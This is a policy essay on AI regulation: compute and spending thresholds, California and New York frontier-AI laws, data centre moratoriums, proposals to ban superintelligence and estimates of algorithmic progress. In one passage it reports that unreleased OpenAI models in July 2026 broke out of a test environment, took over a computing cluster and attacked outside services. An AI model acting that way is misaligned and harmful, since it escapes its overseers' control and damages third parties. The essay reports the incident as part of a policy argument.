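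The US federal government had a compute-based reporting rule for less than 15 months. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered possession of clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Since President Trump revoked the order, the states have written most of the binding American rules. Illinois has passed a law similar to California's and New York's.

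Congress may still override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A Justice Department task force is also targeting California's AI laws, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Regulating the company instead of the model

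A threshold can apply to a company's finances instead of a model's training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug once because it changes little after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI products change constantly, and their safety likewise depends on how the company monitors and protects them.

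A rule about individual models could miss dangers that do not come from any particular model. A company might guard a valuable training method carelessly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous only when used together, if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, which would otherwise come up often because developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and give them new tools. Under a company-based rule, a developer could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or deploying, and report separately before any decision likely to increase capability substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who base much of their case on the technical weaknesses of compute thresholds, also expect a threshold based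 on company spending to need updating less often.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, describes every threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the expert working group behind the report warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies, and considered training compute possibly the most attractive basis for a threshold.

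Headcount is easy to criticise as a measure, because a small team can train a large model. Research spending is harder to criticise, because nobody can train a frontier model without paying for chips. Revenue is a worse measure, because a company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything.

An invented company shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it spent $1.2 billion on frontier research last year and had $100 million in revenue. It trained its largest model on 20,000 H100s for 87 days, at 40 per cent utilisation:

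20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 87 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Trigger | Is the company covered? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: 10²⁶ FLOP | no |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | no |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion in research spending | yes |
| SB 27, the California bill: $1 billion in research spending and 10²⁵ FLOP | yes |

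If the company then used another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning on the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would become a frontier developer in both states and would have to publish a transparency report, but its low revenue would still exempt it from publishing a safety framework.

Conversely, an old software company with $20 billion in revenue might train one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and spend $300 million on AI research that year. It would be a large frontier developer in both states, but the $1 billion trigger would not apply.

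A law that requires both conditions misses everything that either one misses. A law that applies when either is met covers both companies in this example. It also produces more false alarms, but these do little harm if the duty is only to report. SB 53 requires both conditions for its heavier duties because its drafters wanted to spare smaller companies and less capable models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

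The state laws leave another gap for companies already on the list, because they require transparency reports only for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, so Anthropic would not have had to publish reports on them, even if one larger model made it a large frontier developer.

Companies might try to evade a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among the few companies at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to developers far behind the frontier. They have no good answer to that, except that society would need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

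### Preparing for automated research

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to automated AI R&D. Its report responds to the letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to prepare to pace AI development. IFP found good evidence that companies were moving quickly towards full automation, but much less evidence about how much that would accelerate AI or what harm it would do. It therefore recommends preparing to pace research, but not pacing it yet.

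Its version of pacing is conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Even with this pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

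IFP sets five conditions for any measure adopted now. It should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worth having even if the danger never appears. It should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A fixed cap on research compute would be hard to justify under the third condition.

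The report makes 23 recommendations. The main ones on reporting and testing concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. IFP would give it at least $84 million a year, let it place staff inside AI companies and have it draw up the thresholds. CAISI and industry would also develop ways to verify what chips are doing, including a data centre built for full verification. Other recommendations cover biosecurity, electricity supply, tighter controls on chip exports and joint guidelines with China.

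IFP asks companies to voluntarily publish figures on their use of AI in research, but wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models used inside a company. Leaving publication of the research figures voluntary is a weakness, because those figures would show whether a company was approaching a threshold.

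In August, IFP cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks AI can do, and found only limited evidence that automation was speeding up progress. METR has since estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. These estimates strengthen the case for preparing, but they also leave less time for a plan that depends on building institutions first.

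### Government tests and a voluntary accord

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes beyond reporting and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft reasons that these models' abilities may be new and their risks poorly understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Scrutiny would increase with the risk, from a company's own tests to independent assessors and then the government.

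Microsoft would also set graduated limits on autonomous AI research, while leaving people free to use AI in research they direct. It wants legislators to create emergency powers before anyone needs them. A government could first demand more information or tests, then restrict access to computing power if necessary. Compute providers would have to check who was obtaining enough compute to train a frontier model, much as banks check their customers. Under this plan, a precursor triggers an examination, and the results can lead to a prohibition.

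A company could still use the model internally for months while waiting for the government's decision. Microsoft's separate limits on autonomous research would address part of this problem if regulators could see what was happening inside the company.

The US government chose a much weaker arrangement on September 29, when President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies promised to let "independent auditors" help check that their AI behaves as designed, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said they had also agreed to develop "robust internal controls". Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia attended.

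A company that breaks a voluntary promise under the accord faces no legal penalty, although Trump compared the accord to a constitution. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The accord could still be useful if the auditors gained real access and published their findings, because legislators would then have a tested procedure to make compulsory.

In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* stated that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The paper is by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours federal regulation. If that is right, a law with published tests would not necessarily mean more intervention than companies already face, and they would at least know the rules.

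### Does reporting change anything without a power to stop?

Critics of this approach doubt that a report can prevent a disaster if nobody has the authority to act on it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The state laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but New York's law lets the developer change that framework, even to lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

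The reports may also leave out serious incidents. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that incident. Unless it falls under another category, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident in New York only if it results in death or injury, and by then it would be too late to recover the weights.

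None of the three laws stops a training run, which is decisive for Barnett and others who fear an irreversible loss of control. Europe comes closest because it can take a model off the market, but the developer would still have the model and could keep using it elsewhere.

Supporters of this approach reply that governments cannot write or enforce good limits without first collecting information and building institutions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a first step that should generate evidence for later policy. It acknowledges that California will need better evaluators, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates AI research.

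There is some evidence that this is happening. The New York regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, and its annual report must include any changes to the law it recommends. Moses reports that in September 2026, Governor Newsom of California ordered officials to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks AB 1, a California bill introduced in December, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27, introduced the same day, would give new powers to the office that already receives developers' risk assessments.

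But these bills do not prove that reporting caused the change. A series of hacking incidents and faster progress in AI would have put pressure on legislators anyway. The timetable is also slow. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028, and a California register of AI auditors will not start until 2029. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, much of this information will come too late, but there will be time to use it if progress takes ten years instead.

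A reporting law could include a power to halt development from the day it takes effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development, so a developer with good safeguards could continue.

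A power to pause training would still require agreement on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments would have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests persuasive enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and a co-author would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. Under Righetti's assumption, training continues until someone produces convincing evidence of danger, so a government needs years of reports and tests before it can act. If developers have the burden of proof, a lack of evidence is a reason to stop. Since evaluators cannot yet certify that any model is safe, a rule meant only to select models for scrutiny could end up banning them.

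## Stopping data centres or prohibiting superintelligence itself

Reporting laws let developers keep building, but two groups want prohibitions instead. Supporters of a data centre moratorium would stop construction, long before anyone could train a model in the new data centres. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI would ban superintelligence (ASI) itself, and leave chips, data centres and today's models lawful until many countries agree to restrict them together.

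### The federal bill

The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres throughout the United States, including construction already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need.

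The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to end the freeze expressly. Under these laws, federal officials would approve AI products before release, and workers would share in the gains from AI. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and affected communities could refuse them.

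Sanders's case is mainly about jobs and loss of control. The bill begins with ten findings about prominent people, most of them executives. In one, Ford's chief executive predicts that AI will eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States. In another, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Only one of the ten, about a site Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, concerns electricity.

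Ocasio-Cortez put more weight on present harms when she introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes her on government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would pause construction rather than development, since companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. It would still give supporters of regulation some leverage, because companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to accept new laws.

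The bill is unlikely to advance in either house, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### What states and towns have enacted

New York has the only statewide moratorium in force, which Governor Kathy Hochul imposed by executive order on 14 July 2026. President Trump criticised it as harmful to the economy. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order suspends discretionary environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Projects whose applications were complete before 14 July can proceed, as can those that need only routine state approvals. The order lasts until the state finishes a study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged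 communities. Hochul's office expects the study to take up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, complained that "Big Tech has benefited from under-regulation", according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that in early December the bill was still on its way to the governor.

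Maine nearly became the first US state to enact a moratorium on large data centres. Supporters blamed the centres for straining the grid and raising electricity bills, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, but the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed a version that exempted one project at a former paper mill.

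Local governments have gone further than the states. According to Jones Day, more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered moratoriums by July. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a demand by Black environmental groups for a say in what companies build near their homes.

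| Measure | Size covered | When it ends | Main motives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | over 20 MW, or any site used for AI "at scale" | when Congress passes the required laws | jobs, loss of control, bills, environment | introduced |
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | when the state completes its study | grid, bills, environment | in force since July 2026 |
| New York bill | 20 MW or more | after one year | grid, bills, environment, labour protections | passed, awaiting the governor in early December |
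| Maine bill | over 20 MW | November 2027 | grid, bills | vetoed in April 2026 |
| Monterey Park, California | all data centres | never | local opposition | heading for an easy win in June's early results |

The details for Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, come from *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

These motives determine what would satisfy a moratorium's supporters. A data centre with its own clean power plant and a quiet cooling system would meet most of New York's concerns, but its owner could still use it to train a dangerous model. Some states and the White House have preferred voluntary pledges by developers not to pass costs on to local communities. If those pledges worked, many voters would lose their reason to oppose construction, but the pledges would do nothing to address concerns about losing control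 of AI.

The thresholds also reflect concern for the grid. If cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent to the servers' power use, a site just under 50 megawatts could hold about 30,000 H100s, which in a day could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to fall below the threshold. New York also exempts facilities used mainly for research, and an AI company might argue that its training site qualifies.

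### ControlAI's objections

Leahy and Alfour want to stop superintelligence, but they oppose a ban on new American data centres. (They also oppose deregulation, which they think would let companies keep giving away strategic technology.) They argue that companies unable to build data centres would spend the money on better methods instead, and existing sites would then run increasingly powerful models. They cite an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model equal to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. Part of that fall must come from cheaper computing, so it overstates how much the methods have improved.

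They also expect companies to move construction abroad, perhaps to the United Arab Emirates or China. Even if American companies stayed at home and stopped, Chinese ones could continue. Alibaba, for example, has openly made superintelligence a goal.

Leahy and Alfour's last objection to a one-sided ban is that the United States would give up strength and get nothing in return. Armies used AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, biologists rely on AlphaFold and its successors, and AI now does much of the work of writing software. They call such a ban "unilateral disarmament", which would help only if rivals chose to follow.

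### What a freeze would delay

A great deal of computing capacity already exists. In January 2026, the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads, which is almost twice New York City's peak demand.

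Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, put the capacity of data centres of every kind under construction worldwide at more than 23 gigawatts. Arnold expected the 14 largest listed operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported that US spending on data centre buildings, excluding the servers inside, reached a record annual rate of $85 billion, up 73 per cent in a year.

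State and local moratoriums have barely affected these totals. New York had almost no data centres when it acted (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*), although developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to its grid. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that American construction starts were still rising in October despite the cancellations and moratoriums. A developer that is refused in one state can apply in another, as critics of Maine's bill predicted.

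A freeze on permits also takes time to have any effect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, so most of the capacity that a freeze prevents would have opened a year or two after the freeze began. Some of that capacity would have been late anyway. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that as much as half of the capacity planned for the year could miss its date, and a freeze does not delay a project that is still waiting for a power connection.

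The federal bill would have a much faster effect because it stops work in progress. It would probably also stop companies from replacing old chips with new ones, since it prohibits upgrades and counts server racks as part of a data centre. Even so, frontier developers could keep increasing their training runs for a while. Take the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run using all of it would reach

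700,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about seven times the size of a frontier run in 2026. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in about 15 months. A one-year freeze might therefore not reduce the largest training runs at all, if the company was willing to take the chips away from its customers for three months.

Developers could also obtain chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 11 per cent of the world total in January, and that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Data centre space is already scarce, with vacancy in the main markets at only 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). In a bidding war for a fixed supply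 of chips, the richest AI companies would probably win, and universities and small businesses would be the first to run short.

A freeze lasting several years would be more serious. Once developers had used up the spare capacity, they would depend on better methods. MIRI assumes that methods improve threefold a year. Training compute and methods together would then make runs three times as effective each year, instead of 5 × 3 = 15 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40 per cent of the earlier rate:

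ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41.

Progress might slow even more than this, because researchers need chips to test new methods. It might slow less if companies moved their construction budgets into research, as Leahy and Alfour expect. They are right that a freeze would not prevent superintelligence, but someone who wants more time for safety research could still think that slowing progress by more than half would justify a freeze.

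The delay would also outlast the freeze, because builders would need many months to finish the sites they had left. A company can reverse the effects of a cap on research compute in a day by reassigning its chips, so a construction freeze would be harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Would the work move abroad?

Leahy and Alfour's objection about relocation is weaker against the federal bill than against a simple construction ban. The bill would prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on product approval, workers and the environment. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so at first the rule would stop nearly all such exports, and an American company could not ship its chips to the Gulf and build there.

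The export ban also gives other countries a reason to follow, because a government that passed similar laws could buy American chips again. That makes the bill closer to a conditional agreement than to the blind trust that Leahy and Alfour describe. However, the United States would still stop first, and both allies and rivals would lose their supply of American chips.

China is the harder case because it has its own chip makers, including Huawei, and an American export ban would give it another reason to invest in them. But under a construction freeze, American companies would keep their existing chips and go on training, so a freeze is milder than the one-sided halt that MIRI's researchers thought would gain about six months. "Disarmament" is therefore a strong word for the first year of a freeze, though it fits better the longer the freeze lasts and the more China builds in the meantime.

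### Why ControlAI would ban superintelligence alone but not its precursors

Leahy and Alfour treat stopping data centres differently from prohibiting superintelligence because of who suffers when one country abstains. They believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, so it could overthrow the government of the country that built it. A government that agrees with them loses by building one, whatever its rivals do, so it can ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty.

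Precursors can be useful to a country, however. The United States would be worse off if it gave up its new data centres and China did not, though both might be safer if both did. Neither wants to go first, so Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only when a critical mass of countries has joined.

The argument for a unilateral ban depends on the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Suppose a government thinks its own scientists have a 50 per cent chance of controlling one, and a rival's scientists only 20 per cent. If it also expects the rival to build one regardless, it may conclude that building first is safer. It would then see a unilateral ban on superintelligence as disarmament too.

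Conditional agreements have a mixed record. The Paris climate agreement required ratification by at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of emissions, and took effect within a year of its adoption. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and has not taken effect 30 years after it opened for signature. Leahy and Alfour give no number for their critical mass. If it must include both the United States and China, either can block the agreement by staying out; otherwise, the members may have to restrict themselves while the strongest developer continues.

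Waiting for enough countries to join could also make the agreement considerably harder to enforce. Until then, companies can keep building data centres, at $750 billion a year, and inspectors will have more chips to find when the agreement starts.

### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

A government that bans superintelligence has to decide what to prohibit in practice. It cannot wait until a superintelligence exists, because according to Leahy and Alfour nobody could control it. It also cannot prohibit the specific training run that will produce one, because nobody knows in advance which run that will be, and even a developer who sincerely expects an ordinary improvement could be wrong.

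One option is to prohibit projects that aim to build superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said publicly that they are building it. A law against such projects could deter investors and staff, and would let prosecutors use a company's plans as evidence. But companies could describe the same work differently. Anthropic already prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Leahy and Alfour call a euphemism.

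The alternative is to restrict a precursor to superintelligence by limiting training compute, measured capability or the use of AI to do AI research. The limit needs a safety margin. If METR's time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a government that set its limit at a tenth of the level it feared would stop developers about a year before they reached that level.

ControlAI's own enforcement plan includes such limits. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions or trade embargoes on those that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI in military command systems. They also say countries have a right to self-defence against any state pursuing superintelligence. Since the export controls would act as a limit on data centres, their disagreement with Sanders is partly about timing.

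This is a problem for the ban that a country is supposed to adopt alone. To enforce it against its own companies, the United States would have to choose a limit before any treaty existed. It could begin with modest measures, such as placing inspectors inside the few companies at the frontier and requiring approval for their largest runs. American developers would lose almost nothing while they stayed below the limit. Once they reached it, they would have to forgo abilities that a Chinese developer might go on to acquire, the same disadvantage that Leahy and Alfour object to in a moratorium.

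Their distinction is still useful in choosing which precursors to restrict first. A rule that affects a handful of very large training runs sacrifices far fewer benefits than one that stops every new AI data centre, most of which will serve ordinary customers. It also targets the danger more directly. The advantage of the data centre moratorium is that officials can easily enforce it through permits that governments already issue.

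### Disagreements about facts and about who goes first

Evidence should resolve some of this dispute. If developers published the compute behind each model, outsiders could better estimate how much a freeze would slow progress. Permit records from New York and neighbouring states will show whether projects were delayed or moved. Whether anyone could control a superintelligence is also a question of fact, but it may be impossible to settle safely before someone builds one.

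Such evidence cannot show how China would respond to an American freeze. The Senate bill cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both supported one only if other countries did the same. Their statements fit ControlAI's conditional agreements better than a freeze by one country alone.

A short American freeze with a fixed end date could test whether others would follow. By the calculation above, a year's freeze might set back frontier training in the United States very little. But China could do the same calculation and might see no reason to answer such a small concession. A longer freeze would be more persuasive, but the United States would lose more if China ignored it.

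## How long training compute remains a sign of danger

The estimate that a construction freeze would slow AI by more than half assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Other researchers estimate a factor of ten or even sixty. Any threshold written in FLOP that stays useful for about four years at the lowest of these rates would last only about one year at the highest.

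### Why compute predicted capability

For several years, the largest training runs produced the most capable models, because pretraining loss fell reliably as developers added compute and data. Caputo points out that this made regulation easier, since regulators could follow purchases of chips and electricity to see who was preparing a bigger run.

In January 2025, Caputo expected this relationship to break down because developers were running short of text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion. But pretraining did not stall, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster after February 2026 than before. The connection between improvement and the size of training runs changed instead. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so much of Anthropic's improvement probably came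 from something other than larger runs.

### How quickly a threshold decays

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by r each year. A developer can match the model with 10²⁴ FLOP after

t = ln(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln r ≈ 4.6 ÷ ln r years.

If r is 3, this takes 4.2 years. The table gives the result for other rates and other amounts of compute. The last column uses 5 × 10²² FLOP, about what 16 H100s can perform in three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

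| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 5 × 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 | 9.8 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The same arithmetic applies to thresholds already in law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By December 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 using about 8 × 10²³ FLOP if training efficiency tripled each year, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP if it increased tenfold each year.

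Assuming a constant rate may be too optimistic. If AI systems doing research doubled the pace of progress in methods, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) accepts that models trained at the limit it proposes will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any treaty takes effect.

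### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects the main estimates of algorithmic progress and adds a new one. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. The highest comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The lowest come from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues.

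| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | better methods, with data and model size held fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | new designs and methods, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | all training, including post-training |
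| Scher | 16-fold or 57-fold | matching existing models, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher separates catch-up (how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute) from progress at the frontier (how much further the best developers get with the same compute). Catch-up tends to be faster because followers know that the goal is attainable and can often use the first model to produce training data. It is usually the relevant rate for a threshold, because a regulator wants to know how soon a small training run will be able to produce a capability that once took a huge one.

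Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given score was falling. For each of several scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

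Most of the gap between those two numbers comes from a single score. Among models with at least 45 points, the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. Without that group, the same weighted average is about 25-fold. The first model in the group was xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined it about a week later with much less. Scher agrees that nobody improved methods that much in a week. However, the fall is still more than 3,000-fold a year without Grok 3, so Grok 3 alone does not explain it.

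A critic who replied to Scher's post thought such erratic results showed that the method was unreliable. Newer models have also had more chance to train on the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster. But Scher and the critic made fairly similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for a score of 65. The critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold, but warned that this measure would overstate true catch-up.

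Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also point to rapid gains in training efficiency. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a gain of roughly 40-fold a year.

The lower estimates also have problems. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make one of the estimates as much as nine times lower. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they used, so every estimate depends on guesses about a small number of models. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" but still thinks the true rate is several-fold a year, because quite different approaches all give rates of about that size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also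 cites Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

### Better data and larger runs

The source of the improvement also affects how long a threshold lasts. If methods had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different. One explanation is better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, add examples written by other models for the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars a year on data.

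The other explanation is that some new methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with new methods, removed the methods one at a time, and could account for less than 100-fold of that improvement. Much of the rest came from two changes that help more as runs grow: the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. In one comparison reported by Epoch AI, a transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

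If that pattern holds for future methods, a hard limit on training runs will lose its effect more slowly than the headline rates suggest, because developers below the limit cannot get the gains that appear only above it. This favors setting a limit low and early. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to today's runs means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than bigger runs do, and developers can improve their data under any compute limit.

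### What a count of training compute leaves out

Reinforcement learning after pre-training adds a lot of capability for relatively little compute. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models did as well on difficult science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Scher believes that developers of most models up to 2025 used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

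Those two figures show how a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 9 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws. But on reasoning tests, the model might match one pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss and very different scores, suggests that later gains from reinforcement learning were also large.

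Users can further improve results by letting the model reason for longer, which increases inference compute but not training compute. On the index Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 when it answered directly and almost 50 when it reasoned first. Developers cannot report this gain before training, because it depends on how long users later let the model reason.

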